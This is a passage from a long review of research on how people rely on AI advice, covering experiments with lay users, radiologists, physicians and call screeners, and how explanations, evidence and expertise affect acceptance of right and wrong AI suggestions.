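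Vasconcelos and colleagues explain reliance in terms of costs and benefits. People may accept an AI's answer without checking because a check is more trouble than it is worth, and an explanation can change this by making the check cheaper. Their idea and Zhang and colleagues' result both fit a simple formula:

Value of checking = (1 − p) × h × V − c

As before, *p* is the probability that the AI is right and *h* is the share of wrong outputs that the check exposes. *V* is what the user gains by catching a wrong output, and *c* is the effort of checking. The formula leaves out false alarms. If *p* is 0.8 and *V* is 100 points, some invented values for *h* and *c* give these results:

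| Task | How the user checks | h | c | Value of checking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small maze | Solves it herself | 1 | 5 | 15 |
| Large maze, no explanation | Solves it herself | 1 | 30 | −10 |
| Large maze, AI draws its path | Follows the path | 1 | 5 | 15 |
| Clear biography | Reads the text and highlights | 0.8 | 3 | 13 |
| Ambiguous biography | Reads the text and highlights | 0.1 | 3 | −1 |

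The drawn path matters most for the large maze because it greatly reduces the effort of checking. A small maze is worth checking even without it. With the ambiguous biography, the check fails because the user has no firm answer of her own to compare with the AI's, not because checking takes too much effort. The highlights don't give her that answer.

Both findings therefore fit Fok and Weld's view that explanations help when they let people verify an answer. The formula also suggests why payment matters in such experiments. Zhang and colleagues paid participants a one-penny bonus for each correct answer, so *V* was small. People who care more about the result may check more carefully.

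Domain knowledge can help with the ambiguous cases because it can raise *h*. An investor who can't tell whether a loan is risky gains little from learning which numbers the AI used, but she may gain more from learning how experienced lenders interpret them. Zhang and colleagues similarly propose that, for difficult decisions, a system could provide information that people in the field already reason with, such as medical papers or diagrams of heart murmurs, instead of explaining how the model works. They also mention a more radical option, in which the AI helps the user compare several hypotheses without making a recommendation.

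### When the explanation is an argument

In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026) used logical reasoning questions from the LSAT, the US law school admission test. These questions contain everything needed to answer them, so they require careful reading but no knowledge of law. Eighty people each answered ten questions with advice from ChatGPT-5, which was right on six and wrong on four.

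The researchers divided participants into four groups of 20. Everyone saw the AI's answer. Three of the groups also saw either a written explanation by the AI, an explanation by a human expert, or the probability that the AI gave to each option. *Recovery* is the share of the AI's wrong answers that people replaced with the correct one:

| What people saw | Followed right answers | Recovered from wrong answers | Overall accuracy |
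|---|---|---|---|
| AI's answer only | 62.5% | 27.5% | 48.5% |
| Plus AI's written explanation | 89.2% | 47.5% | 72.5% |
| Plus expert's explanation | 68.3% | 36.2% | 55.5% |
| Plus probabilities | 55.0% | 35.0% | 47.0% |

People given the AI's explanations followed more of its right answers and corrected more of its wrong ones. Neither general caution nor greater willingness to accept advice could produce both changes. They were also the only group to do better than the AI alone, which scored 60%.

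The explanations helped mainly by leading people to accept more of the AI's right answers, which accounted for 16 points of the 24-point gain over seeing only the answer. The other 8 points came from correcting more wrong answers, but participants still left more than half of the AI's errors uncorrected.

A written argument may work well here because a reader can check each step against the question, and a careful reader may notice when the AI has assumed something the passage doesn't state. The model that misled people in Jones and colleagues' experiments had instructions to argue for a particular answer. The model here explained its own prediction, which may have made its mistakes easier to see.

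The size of the effect is uncertain. The groups were small, and the paper gives identical test statistics for recovery and accuracy, so one of the two may be a misprint. No group answered the LSAT questions without AI, so it is impossible to tell how many of the wrong answers people would have got right on their own.

The advantage did not appear with visual puzzles. Cohen and colleagues gave 100 people grids of shapes with one panel missing and asked them to work out which panel completed the pattern. The AI was again right 60% of the time. People without AI solved 24.6% of the puzzles, and the four groups with AI solved between 53.5% and 60.5%. Adding explanations, heatmaps or probabilities to the AI's answer made no clear difference.

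People who saw written explanations of the puzzles followed 84.2% of the right answers but recovered from only 16.2% of the wrong ones. Those shown probabilities recovered from 37.5% of the wrong ones. The differences in recovery between the groups were not quite statistically significant (*p* = 0.055).

In another experiment, 27 people answered similar puzzles in stages, and seeing an explanation raised their confidence but not their accuracy. Their accuracy was 37.0% before they saw any advice, 49.8% after they saw the AI's answer and 48.8% after they also saw an explanation. Their average confidence barely changed when they saw the answer, but rose from 3.61 to 3.81 out of 5 when they saw the explanation.

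The contrast with the LSAT questions may reflect what participants could check. Most educated adults can follow an argument in plain language, but someone who can't find the pattern in a grid may not be able to tell whether a description of it is correct. However, the puzzle explanations came from a different, older model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, so their quality may account for part of the gap.

### Telling people how the system works

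A designer might tell users more about the system instead of teaching them about the subject. *Credit where credit is due* (Belton, Bogiatzis-Gibbons and colleagues, 2025), a research note published by the UK's Financial Conduct Authority, tested this with 8,860 adults. For each of five fictional credit applications, participants imagined they were the applicant and decided whether to accept the algorithm's decision or challenge it.

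Some of the decisions were wrong because the algorithm had used incorrect data about the applicant. Others were wrong because of a flaw in the way it reached decisions, such as ignoring a relevant fact. Each participant saw one of four kinds of explanation:

- a description of all the data available to the algorithm
- the features that were important to the decision
- a combination of the two
- the same combination with the exact rule that the algorithm had applied

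On average, people judged the decisions best when they saw only the description of the data. The description helped them challenge flaws in the algorithm's logic but made them worse at noticing incorrect data. People who learned more about the algorithm's inner workings felt more confident in their ability to judge decisions but were worse at it.

Belton and colleagues offer two possible reasons. One is that extra information gives people more to read, which makes an error harder to spot. The other is that explaining an algorithm's logic may lead people to check whether it followed its rule, when they should be asking whether the rule is sensible. For example, an applicant who learns that the lender rejects anyone with a missed payment might confirm that she missed one and accept the decision, without asking whether a single missed payment years ago should matter.

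A list of the available data leaves that question open, so people may be more likely to use their own understanding of what makes someone able to repay a loan, though this is only a possible reading of the result. The experiment also used a simplified standard of correctness, based on predictions of who would fall behind on payments, and real lenders may decide differently.

Warnings about what a system does badly are another kind of knowledge about AI. *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI* tested such warnings on 418 people in the UK who judged an AI's predictions about 15 skin lesions. For each lesion, they saw a score for melanoma, a score for how reliable the prediction was likely to be, and a map of the parts of the image that influenced the prediction.

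Before they started, participants received one of five introductions. The first had no examples. Three others had two examples of confident predictions, two of unconfident ones, or one of each. The last also demonstrated the model's limits by showing that rotating, blurring or brightening a photograph could greatly change the prediction for the same lesion.

The researchers compared people's ratings with how the AI had performed on the cases they saw. Only the demonstration of limits reliably affected calibration, and only for ratings of individual cases. Which cases a person saw explained much more of the variation than the introduction did.

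Participants' ratings did not become better calibrated over the 15 cases, which fits Jones and colleagues' finding that people learn little from an assistant's mistakes without feedback. Participants also had trouble separating their trust in a prediction from their estimate of its accuracy, so the case ratings may have measured much the same impression several times.

The demonstration gave people a reason to doubt predictions made from poor photographs, but it did not teach them how to recognise melanoma. The researchers tested how well participants already knew the ABCDE rule, a checklist of warning signs for skin cancer. An experiment that taught the rule to half of the participants would be more comparable to the lending experiment.

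### Giving people the evidence

A system can also give lay people knowledge about the specific case. In *Show me the evidence*, Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026) did this with claims from fact-checking websites. An AI model predicted whether each claim was true or false and displayed a certainty level with each prediction. Participants could open the two documents it had based the prediction on.

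Each of the 208 participants judged eight claims. One group saw explanations of the verdict, another saw explanations of the model's uncertainty (for example, that the two documents conflicted), and a third saw only the verdict and a percentage. Within each group, the researchers varied whether the AI was right and whether it was certain from claim to claim.

Participants overwhelmingly named the documents as the most useful source of information, whether the AI was right or wrong, certain or uncertain. They also found the explanations helpful, especially when the AI was right or highly confident. Participants who had explanations used the documents less often, but turned to them when an explanation seemed inadequate or flawed.

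That pattern is encouraging, because people seem to have used the explanation as a shortcut and the evidence as a check. But a rating of usefulness doesn't show that someone rejected the AI's incorrect predictions. People who trusted the AI more tended to rely more on its explanations and less on the documents, so those who most needed to check its predictions may have been the least likely to do so.

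The effort of opening a source also matters. Warren and colleagues put the documents in the same window as the AI's verdict. In an earlier question-answering experiment they cite, people had to follow links to outside sources, and they clicked on at least one only 22–28% of the time. Answers with sources still reduced overreliance in that experiment, perhaps because the sources' names were reassuring in themselves. All the sources were accurate, so the experiment couldn't show what happens when a respectable source doesn't support the answer.

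When Warren and colleagues first tested their task, people often ignored the AI because they could work out the answer from the documents. The researchers then stopped asking participants whether each claim was true. Instead, participants had up to five minutes per claim to choose between using the AI's prediction and doing more research. Choosing more research is a sensible option for people without expertise because it lets them act on a doubt without knowing the correct answer.

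With the documents, participants still had to use their judgement. Warren and colleagues had left out the names of the sources so that familiar ones wouldn't sway people, and participants tried to infer from the text how reliable each document was.

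## Does expertise protect people from wrong AI advice?

Experts can use their own knowledge to notice errors that nobody points out, whereas the investors in Dikmen and Burns's experiment relied on a display for their knowledge of lending. In *The Role of Domain Expertise in User Trust*, Nourani, King and Ragan (2020) studied how this ability affects trust, using a simulated AI system that identified insects and spiders in photographs.

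Of the 111 participants, 55 had taken at least a year of university courses in entomology, the study of insects, and 56 knew little or nothing about it. Everyone saw the same 40 animal photographs, each with the system's answer and a map of the parts of the image that supposedly supported it. The system named 19 animals correctly and 21 wrongly. About half of each group saw all the correct answers first, and the rest started with all the wrong ones. After every five photographs, participants rated their trust in the system from 1 to 7.

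The novices trusted the system about equally in either order, and at the end they overestimated its accuracy. The maps may have contributed. An entomologist drew them to show the features she would use herself, so even wrong names came with sensible-looking explanations.

The experts' trust depended on what they saw first. Those who saw the correct names first started with high trust and lowered it as they saw more mistakes. Those who saw the mistakes first started with low trust and raised it only slightly, even though the last 19 names were all correct. One of them noticed the improvement but had found the earlier mistakes "too scandalous" to trust the system again.

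Without feedback, the students in Jones and colleagues' experiments learned almost nothing from an assistant's mistakes. The entomologists in Nourani and colleagues' experiment could tell for themselves when the system was wrong, so they could judge it by its track record. But their trust fell when the system's accuracy fell and barely recovered when its accuracy improved. The experiment measured trust, not reliance, so it doesn't show whether experts who had lost trust would have rejected correct identifications if they had needed to act on them.

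### Radiologists who saw wrong suggestions

Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, tested how experts respond to wrong AI advice. Automation bias is the tendency to favour suggestions from automated systems. In their experiment, 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms (breast X-rays) and gave each a BI-RADS category, a standard rating of how suspicious it looks. Next to each mammogram, they saw a category they believed came from an AI system.

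There was no real AI system. The researchers had chosen the suggestions, and they made the first 10 correct so that the system would look reliable. Of the next 40, they made 12 wrong. These are the shares of mammograms that the radiologists rated correctly:

| Radiologists | Suggestion right | Suggestion wrong | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% | 59.9 points |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% | 56.5 points |
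| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% | 36.8 points |

The most and least experienced radiologists differed in accuracy by only 2.6 percentage points when the AI's suggestion was right, but by almost 26 points when it was wrong. Experience therefore helped protect them when the AI was wrong, but even the very experienced radiologists got more than half of those cases wrong.

The figures compare readings made with right suggestions to readings made with wrong ones, so they don't show how many of the 12 mammograms the radiologists would have misjudged without AI. Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in medical diagnosis, adds that 12 errors in 40 is far more than systems in clinical use make and that no patient's care depended on the readings. The experiment shows that wrong suggestions can mislead experienced radiologists, but it is a poor basis for estimating how often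 that happens in clinics.

Experience also makes less difference to average accuracy when the AI is wrong less often. With the experiment's mix of 70% right and 30% wrong suggestions, very experienced radiologists would rate about 71% of mammograms correctly and inexperienced ones about 62%. If they behaved the same way with a system that was right 95% of the time, the figures would be about 80% and 77%. A hospital that looked only at average accuracy might conclude that experience hardly matters, although it would still matter a great deal for patients whose mammograms the AI got wrong.

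An AI system can also mislead radiologists by failing to mark something. Unlike a wrong mark, a missing one doesn't draw their attention to anything they can examine and disagree with. Sánchez describes an experiment in which ten breast-screening readers from the UK's National Health Service examined 60 cases with and without AI. For cancers the AI missed, the readers' median detection rate was 71% without AI and 39% with it. The experiment was small and included an unusually large number of AI errors, but it compared the same readers with and without AI.

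### Doctors who already have a diagnosis in mind

Primary care clinicians resisted wrong AI advice much better than lay people did in a study of skin disease, according to Zewe's MIT News article *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*. The lay people decided whether a mole was cancerous, while the clinicians had the harder task of listing the possible diagnoses for a skin condition. Some participants saw only the AI's prediction and its confidence. Others also saw similar images, a heat map or an explanation by a language model.

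The lay people became more accurate with AI, mainly because they deferred to a model that was usually right. Wrong advice misled them, especially when a language model explained it. The clinicians were resilient to wrong advice and did best with the prediction alone.

The two groups did different tasks, so their knowledge may not be the only reason for the difference. However, the researchers also gave the clinicians' task to medical students. *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, an article from Columbia's biomedical informatics department, reports that the students deferred to wrong advice noticeably more than experienced doctors did. Since both did the same task, this suggests that clinical experience helps beyond what people learn in medical school.

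Orson Xu, the study's lead author, thinks clinicians start with a diagnosis and check the AI against it, while lay people use the AI's explanation to form an opinion. People who saw an explanation before trying to make a diagnosis deferred more to the AI, which supports this account.

It may also explain part of the contrast with mammography. A radiologist who hesitates between two neighbouring BI-RADS categories doesn't have a firm answer, so a suggestion can easily sway her. Similarly, people in Zhang and colleagues' experiment accepted more wrong predictions when the biographies were ambiguous. But nobody has compared the two medical tasks directly, and the ten correct suggestions at the start of the mammography experiment may have mattered just as much.

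### Physicians trained to use AI

Experts might be harder to mislead if they knew more about AI. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial from 2025 with 44 physicians in Pakistan. All had completed a 20-hour course on what language models can do, how to write prompts and how to evaluate the output critically.

Each physician had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases. They could choose whether to consult diagnostic suggestions from ChatGPT-4o, and could also use conventional resources. Half received the chatbot's original suggestions, which had no errors. For the other half, the researchers inserted errors into the suggestions for three of the six cases. According to NEJM Clinician, a digest of medical research, about 70% of each group consulted ChatGPT.

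Reviewers who didn't know which group a physician belonged to scored the reasoning, including the list of possible diagnoses, the evidence for and against them, and the proposed next steps. The average score was 84.9% with sound suggestions and 73.3% with flawed ones. The physicians' preferred diagnosis was correct in 90.5% of cases with sound suggestions and 76.1% with flawed ones. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14.0 percentage points for the reasoning score and 18.3 for the preferred diagnosis.

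These averages include the three cases in which both groups saw sound suggestions. If the whole loss came from the other three, it averaged about twice as much in those cases, or roughly 28 points for reasoning and 37 points for the preferred diagnosis.

Twenty hours of training was not enough to protect the physicians in this trial. But as Sánchez points out, every participant had taken the course, so the trial can't show whether training reduces the harm. Untrained physicians might have done even worse.

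A physician can't learn from a course on AI which of six AI suggestions is wrong. She has to work that out from the symptoms, the test results and her knowledge of the diseases. Training in AI may lead her to check suggestions this way more often, but it can't replace checking them.

*Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2026) describes a later trial in which 72 physicians trained in AI diagnosed six cases with optional suggestions from ChatGPT-5.1. Three of the suggestions again contained deliberate errors. Half of the physicians also learned how accurate ChatGPT was on a benchmark, and saw an accuracy rating and a traffic-light warning for each suggestion. The ratings were averages from three other language models.

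The physicians who received this information scored 7.6 percentage points higher (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). They received the general figure and the ratings together, so the trial can't show how much each one helped. The ratings seem more likely to have helped, because only the ratings differed between sound and flawed suggestions.

The ratings may also work less well outside the trial. The researchers planted the errors, so there was no particular reason for the three other models to make the same ones. When ChatGPT makes its own mistake because of something common in medical texts, models trained on the same texts may well make the same mistake and turn the light green.

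### When experts reject good advice

Knowledge can also make people too reluctant to accept AI advice. Sánchez describes a randomised trial in which 50 physicians worked through complex cases with conventional resources. Half could also use GPT-4, a language model from 2023. The median score was 76% with the model and 74% without it, a difference that chance could easily explain. GPT-4 scored 92% by itself, so physicians with access to it missed most of its potential benefit. The researchers suggested that the physicians may have written poor prompts, stuck to their first ideas or dismissed correct suggestions, but didn't test these explanations.

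*The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* (Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues, 2026) reports a study of 455 people who considered themselves knowledgeable about money. Each participant made eight decisions on subjects such as credit cards, debts and pensions. Each decision had two good options and two or three clearly worse ones. Participants chose an option, saw the AI's advice and could then change their choice. They never learned whether they had been right.

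The AI's advice was always sound. For one group, it gave advice on every decision. For the other, it withheld advice on two of the first six decisions and displayed "No advice available". The researchers then compared how often people switched to the AI's recommendation in the last two decisions, where both groups received advice. They counted the 30% of participants with the highest ratings of their own financial skill as "experts":

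| | AI always gave advice | AI sometimes withheld advice |
|---|---|---|
| Self-rated experts | 38.2% | 53.3% |
| Everyone else | 73.4% | 68.1% |

The 38.2% overstates the problem, because someone who had already chosen a good option lost nothing by keeping it. Decisions where a self-rated expert had chosen badly give clearer evidence. In those cases, experts who always got advice switched to the recommended option 56.7% of the time at first, but only 41.4% later. The rate changed less among experts who sometimes got no advice from the AI, going from 60.6% to 67.2%. These percentages are rough because they come from 182 decisions in total.

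The decline occurred even though the advice never got worse. Wolczynski and colleagues suspect that people who are confident in their own judgement find it tiring to keep reconciling it with someone else's. The experts did report less mental effort when the AI sometimes withheld advice (2.1 out of 5, compared with 2.6). But the researchers estimate that the reduced effort accounted for only about 2 of the 15 points by which acceptance rose, leaving most of the rise unexplained.

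Participants' sense of their own expertise predicted how they would respond to an AI that sometimes withheld advice, but the quality of their choices before seeing advice did not. Feeling expert and being expert often go together, but only real expertise helps a person recognise which advice to reject.

Greater acceptance did no harm in this experiment because all the advice was good. With a system that made mistakes, the same change could increase overreliance, unless the system withheld advice when it was likely to be wrong. The system in the experiment withheld advice at random.

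Professionals discount good advice too. Wolczynski and colleagues cite research by Logg and colleagues in which professional forecasters gave less weight to an algorithm's advice than lay people did, and made less accurate forecasts as a result. They also cite *Augmenting Medical Diagnosis Decisions*, which describes experiments with 68 novice and 12 experienced physicians. By their account, wrong advice misled novices more easily, while experienced radiologists were more likely to ignore correct advice, especially if it contradicted their first diagnosis.

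The physicians in those experiments explained their thinking aloud or in interviews and questionnaires. Many of the wrong diagnoses came from physicians failing to monitor their own reasoning. A doctor needs to notice when the AI disagrees with her and ask how strong her own reasons are. Otherwise, her experience can lead her to reject correct advice as readily as wrong advice.

### People who overrate their own competence

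He, Kuiper and Gadiraju (2023), in *Knowing About Knowing*, examined what happens when people think they are better at a task than they are. They gave 249 lay people logic questions with advice from an AI that was right on four questions out of every six. After the first six questions, participants estimated how many they had answered correctly with the AI's help. The researchers then grouped them by whether the estimate was too low, accurate or too high:

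| Estimate of own score | Final answers correct | RAIR | RSR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Too low | 72% | 65% | 67% |
| Accurate | 61% | 58% | 41% |
| Too high | 45% | 27% | 27% |

In this experiment, overconfident people had the lowest RAIR (switching to the AI's right answers) and the lowest RSR (keeping their own right answers), so they were poor at telling when to listen. If they were simply stubborn, their RSR would have been high. However, the difference in RSR between them and the people with accurate estimates was small enough to be due to chance.

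Part of the pattern comes from how the researchers formed the groups. They used the same six questions to sort people and to measure their reliance. A person who happened to handle those questions badly got a low score, which made her estimate more likely to be too high. The table therefore exaggerates how much overconfidence changes reliance.

The same problem affects a test of training. Some participants answered four practice questions and were given the right answers and explanations of their mistakes. On a new set of questions, those who had overrated themselves improved, with RAIR rising from 24% to 36% and RSR from 29% to 52%. Those who had underrated themselves got worse, with RAIR falling from 68% to 45% and RSR from 72% to 30%.

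He and colleagues suggest that the practice questions helped the first group see their limits and led the second group to overestimate themselves relative to the AI. But people who score unusually low or high on six questions will tend to score closer to their usual level on the next six, even without practice. The practice did reduce the average error in participants' estimates of their own scores from 1.67 questions to 1.14, though chance may account for some of that too.

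### Screening calls about children at risk

Experiments can show how people respond to errors that researchers planted, but professionals at work have more information, more experience with the task and more reason to care. A fault in a computer system in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, created a rare chance to observe professionals at work.

When someone calls the county's child-welfare hotline, a call screener decides whether to send the case for investigation. In August 2016 the county began showing screeners a score from 1 to 20, which software calculates from administrative records. The score estimates the risk that the authorities will remove a child from home or receive another call about the child. If the estimated risk of removal is high enough, the system marks the case as a mandatory investigation, and the screener needs a supervisor's approval to close it.

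For some time, the software wrongly read some records as zero, so some scores were wrong. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, recalculated the scores and found that most of those the screeners had seen were correct or nearly so, but some were far off.

The screeners were good at catching scores that were too low. When the displayed score was between 11 and 15, they sent almost 60% of calls for investigation if the correct score was higher, and about 30% otherwise. The additional investigations were worth making, because the social workers who visited the families opened a case for more than half of those whose score had been too low, compared with 15% of the others.

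The screeners also investigated about the same share of the calls where investigation should have been mandatory, regardless of the score they saw, even when the displayed risk of removal was more than 12 points too low.

They caught fewer of the scores that were too high. They closed 34% of all the cases marked as mandatory and 43% of those the system had marked by mistake, a modest difference. Needing a supervisor's approval may have discouraged them from overruling the system.

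The screeners had paid some attention to the scores. Before the county introduced the system, they investigated 58% of the calls that would have counted as mandatory, and afterwards they investigated 71%.

The screeners may not have realised that the scores were wrong. A screener who weighs the score together with the call and the family's records will go against a wrong score more often than a right one, even if she never suspects a fault. If a caller describes something alarming, she may send the case for investigation despite a score of 12, with the same result for the child as if she had discovered the error.

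### Radiologists who questioned the AI and those who did not

The screeners could check a score against other evidence, but professionals don't always do so. In *To Engage or Not to Engage with AI for Critical Judgments*, Lebovitz, Lifshitz-Assaf and Levina (2022) observed radiologists in three departments of a large US hospital. The departments used AI tools to help diagnose lung cancer, diagnose breast cancer and assess bone age. In the lung and breast departments, radiologists made their own judgement before looking at the AI's results. The tools marked places on an image without giving reasons, and their findings usually differed from the radiologist's in some way.

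The lung radiologists investigated these disagreements. They were looking for nodules, small white spots that may be cancer and are easy to confuse with blood vessels or bone. When the AI marked a spot they hadn't noticed, they zoomed in, scrolled through neighbouring images, changed the contrast and compared older scans. One radiologist examined three possible nodules that the AI had marked and he had not, then accepted two and rejected the third. Another recognised two of the AI's marks as pieces of bone.

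Lebovitz and colleagues call this *AI interrogation*. It took time, but the radiologists thought it worthwhile and felt more confident in their diagnoses, including when they overruled the AI.

The breast radiologists did not investigate in this way and did not use the AI's results. They typically examined more than 100 patients a day and spent less than three minutes on each. One complained that the tissue the AI had marked looked just like normal tissue elsewhere in the image. Radiologists in the breast and bone-age departments either regularly ignored the AI or accepted its results without much reflection.

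All of these radiologists were specialists, so a lack of expertise can't explain the difference, but what they needed to know may explain some of it. The lung radiologists mainly worried about overlooking a nodule. A mark on the scan shows them where to look, and they can then judge the spot themselves. The breast radiologists found it harder to decide whether an abnormality was malignant than to find it, and a mark doesn't help with that decision. This fits Fok and Weld's argument that AI helps people most when they can verify its answer.

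Lebovitz and colleagues studied how the radiologists worked but didn't measure how often they were right. Questioning the AI probably improved the lung diagnoses, but the observations can't establish that. They also don't show that the breast radiologists were wrong to ignore a tool whose results they couldn't interpret.

### Knowing what the system does not know

De-Arteaga and colleagues think the call screeners did well partly because they had information that the score didn't reflect. They had heard the call, and they could open the original records to see a family's history even when the software had read it as zero. They had also learned to make these decisions before the score existed, so they knew how to interpret the records without it.

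Information that the system lacks is especially useful for catching its errors. If a doctor knows that her patient takes methotrexate but the system doesn't have that information, she can reject its recommendation of trimethoprim even if the system interprets everything else better than she does.

A display can also discourage people from using what they know. The county's screeners saw a score but not the input values used to calculate it. De-Arteaga and colleagues note that showing those values might have revealed the fault, because screeners could have noticed that a family's history was missing. But it might also have led them to trust the displayed values and stop opening the original records.

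*Does AI Crowd Out Context?*, a working paper from the business school INSEAD, tested this danger in an experiment where radiologists assessed chest X-rays with or without an AI prediction, and with or without the patient's clinical history. The AI prediction was based only on the X-ray. The researchers compared the radiologists' assessments with a benchmark that used all the information.

Without AI, the history brought radiologists closer to the benchmark, especially in the cases where it was most informative. When they saw the history together with the AI's prediction, they ended up further from the benchmark in those same cases.

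Radiologists should give the history somewhat less weight when they have AI, because AI gives them more information about the image. Suppose that the image and the history are equally informative, so each should get half the weight. If AI makes the evidence from the image twice as precise, the history should get a third of the weight, a reduction of 17 percentage points. In the experiment, the history lost about 2.6 times as much of its value as this kind of reasoning would justify. In the invented example, that would be a reduction of 43 points, leaving the history with a weight of 7%.

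The radiologists remained active when they had AI, but they engaged less with the patient's history and stayed closer to the AI's prediction. This decline in engagement appeared in all but the most skilled groups. Many hospitals keep a doctor in charge because she knows things about the patient that the AI doesn't, but the AI's prediction can draw her attention away from that information.

### What happens in everyday use

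Even if experts follow some wrong advice, they may still do better with AI than without it. The MASAI trial, which Sánchez reviews, tested this in Sweden's breast-screening programme. It randomly assigned about 106,000 women to AI-supported reading of their mammograms or to standard double reading.

With AI, the programme detected 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 without it, and the radiologists' workload fell by 44%. The programme correctly cleared 98.5% of women without cancer in both groups. Cancers found between screenings were no more common with AI (1.55 per 1,000 women, compared with 1.76).

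These results are compatible with the mammography experiment by Dratsch and colleagues. If wrong suggestions are rare, a system can improve results overall while misleading radiologists when it is wrong. The MASAI figures measure how the radiologists and the AI performed together, so they don't show how often the radiologists rejected a wrong AI result.

Other systems have performed badly without users realising. The Epic Sepsis Model warns hospital staff when a patient may have sepsis. Hundreds of US hospitals adopted it before anyone had evaluated it independently. An evaluation of 38,455 hospital stays then found that it missed two-thirds of sepsis cases and about 88% of its alerts were false.

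Sánchez observes that clinicians see such alerts one patient at a time and can't judge from them how a model performs across a population. A doctor may rightly dismiss several false alerts in a week without learning that this is typical of the model. She is even less likely to notice the patients for whom it gave no alert. Her medical knowledge helps with each case she examines, but measuring the model's reliability requires counting the cases.

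### What field data cannot show

Records of everyday work usually contain the final decision but not what the person would have decided without AI. In Allegheny County, a screener who investigated a family with a high score may have followed the score or intended to investigate anyway. Researchers can't calculate RAIR or RSR from such records, because both require the person's answer before seeing the AI's advice.

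The correct answer is often missing too. Social workers visited only the families that the screeners had sent for investigation, so if a screener wrongly closed a case, the mistake may never have appeared in the data. Even for the families they visited, the available measure is whether a social worker decided to open a case, which is itself a judgement.

Field data also make it hard to find out why people resisted an error. It would be unethical to give screeners false scores at random, so De-Arteaga and colleagues had to rely on a fault that had already happened. They couldn't vary the screeners' access to records or their experience to see which mattered more. So it is uncertain whether people who have never done the job without a score on the screen would catch as many errors.

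This kind of error was also unusually easy to catch. The software had misread records that the screeners could open, and researchers could later work out the correct score. When a model reads every record correctly but still makes a bad prediction, screeners have no misread record to find, and researchers have no corrected score to compare with the screeners' decisions.

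## Does showing evidence help professionals reject wrong answers as well as accept right ones?

One way doctors decide whether to follow a colleague's advice is to check the published research behind it. *Harnessing Biomedical Literature to Calibrate Clinicians' Trust in AI Decision Support Systems* (2023), by Qian Yang of Cornell University and her co-authors, applies this approach to advice from AI. Their prototype uses GPT-3, an early large language model, to find and summarise studies relevant to an AI system's suggestion. The doctor sees the suggestion, the patient's history and test results, and research on how valid the suggestion is and whether it applies to this patient.

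Most earlier tools tried to help doctors by explaining the algorithm or its training data. Yang calls this insufficient in Newswise's *AI tool gains doctors' trust by giving advice like a colleague*. *Clinical Evidence Engine* (Hou, Zhang and colleagues, 2021), an earlier project that Yang also worked on, gives one reason. Clinicians sometimes distrusted a prediction even when they fully understood how the software had made it, because medicine treats randomised trials as strong evidence and a model's inference from patient records as weak. Doctors also have only two or three minutes to search the literature for each decision, so software that finds the right study could let them make a check they would otherwise skip.

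Yang hoped that evidence from journals and clinical trials would let doctors judge each recommendation on its own merits, according to *When do doctors trust the AI's recommendation*. Her team tried the prototype with clinicians in neurology, psychiatry and palliative care, who said they appreciated the evidence, according to Healio's *AI offers medical advice to clinicians like a colleague* (2023). The study was qualitative and did not test whether seeing the evidence led clinicians to reject more wrong suggestions.

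### Trials that measured trust

*Atomic Fact-Checking Increases Clinician Trust in Large Language Model Recommendations* (Adams, Marx and colleagues, 2026) reports a much larger test of a similar idea. The tool splits a cancer treatment recommendation into individual claims and links each one to a guideline, using Vladika and colleagues' method. In a randomised trial, 356 clinicians gave 7,476 trust ratings. The share of clinicians expressing trust rose from 26.9% to 66.5%.

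The effect was large, at 0.94 standard deviations. More traditional ways of making a system transparent raised trust by 0.25 to 0.50 standard deviations.

The increase could mean two very different things. Suppose that 80% of a tool's recommendations are right and that clinicians start out trusting right and wrong ones equally. Either of these invented outcomes would produce the same overall figure:

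| | Trusted before | Trusted after, if the evidence helps clinicians tell right from wrong | Trusted after, if the evidence only persuades |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right recommendations | 26.9% | 80% | 66.5% |
| Wrong recommendations | 26.9% | 12.5% | 66.5% |
| All recommendations | 26.9% | 66.5% | 66.5% |

Adams and colleagues' result does not separate trust in right recommendations from trust in wrong ones, so it doesn't show whether trust became better calibrated. Higher trust might still be an improvement, because trust of 26.9% was too low if most of the recommendations were right. But the checker in Vladika and colleagues' tests missed at least half of the hallucinations, so some false claims would reach clinicians with a guideline link beside them.

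A trial with urologists has the same limitation. Carl, Hetz and colleagues built UroBot, a chatbot that answers questions about urological cancers from retrieved guidelines and shows a preview of the source text. In *Enhancing clinicians' trust in large language models via transparent source attribution* (2026), 30 urologists compared it with ChatGPT on ten cases:

| Urologists' assessment | UroBot | ChatGPT |
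|---|---|---|
| Recommendation correct | 73% | 50% |
| Source attribution | 74% | 30% |
| Sources verifiable | 84% | 35% |

The urologists also trusted UroBot more, which seems reasonable because they judged its recommendations to be correct more often. The difference in judged accuracy makes the effect of the citations hard to isolate, since the urologists might have preferred the more accurate chatbot even without them. A fairer test would show urologists the same answers with and without citations.

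ChatGPT's citations were non-existent or outdated in 28% of cases, and 83% gave no specific section. UroBot pointed to the right page and subsection every time, which lets a doctor check the source much more quickly. But a source that she can find and read may still fail to support the recommendation. Carl and colleagues report ratings and preferences, but not how often the urologists rejected a wrong recommendation.

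### When a citation seems to support the answer

Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) measured this in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*. They built CORA, a system that searches dermatology guidelines and a textbook. If the first results are inadequate, it searches again, up to twice. A language model then answers from the ten best passages and lists the ones it used.

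The study involved 46 physicians from 21 countries who treat skin conditions. Most had at least four years' experience since finishing their specialist training. Each answered 16 multiple-choice questions, which gave 736 decisions in all. For each question, the physician:

1. chose an answer alone
2. saw CORA's answer and the passages it cited
3. rated whether each passage contained enough information to support CORA's answer
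4. kept or changed the first answer.

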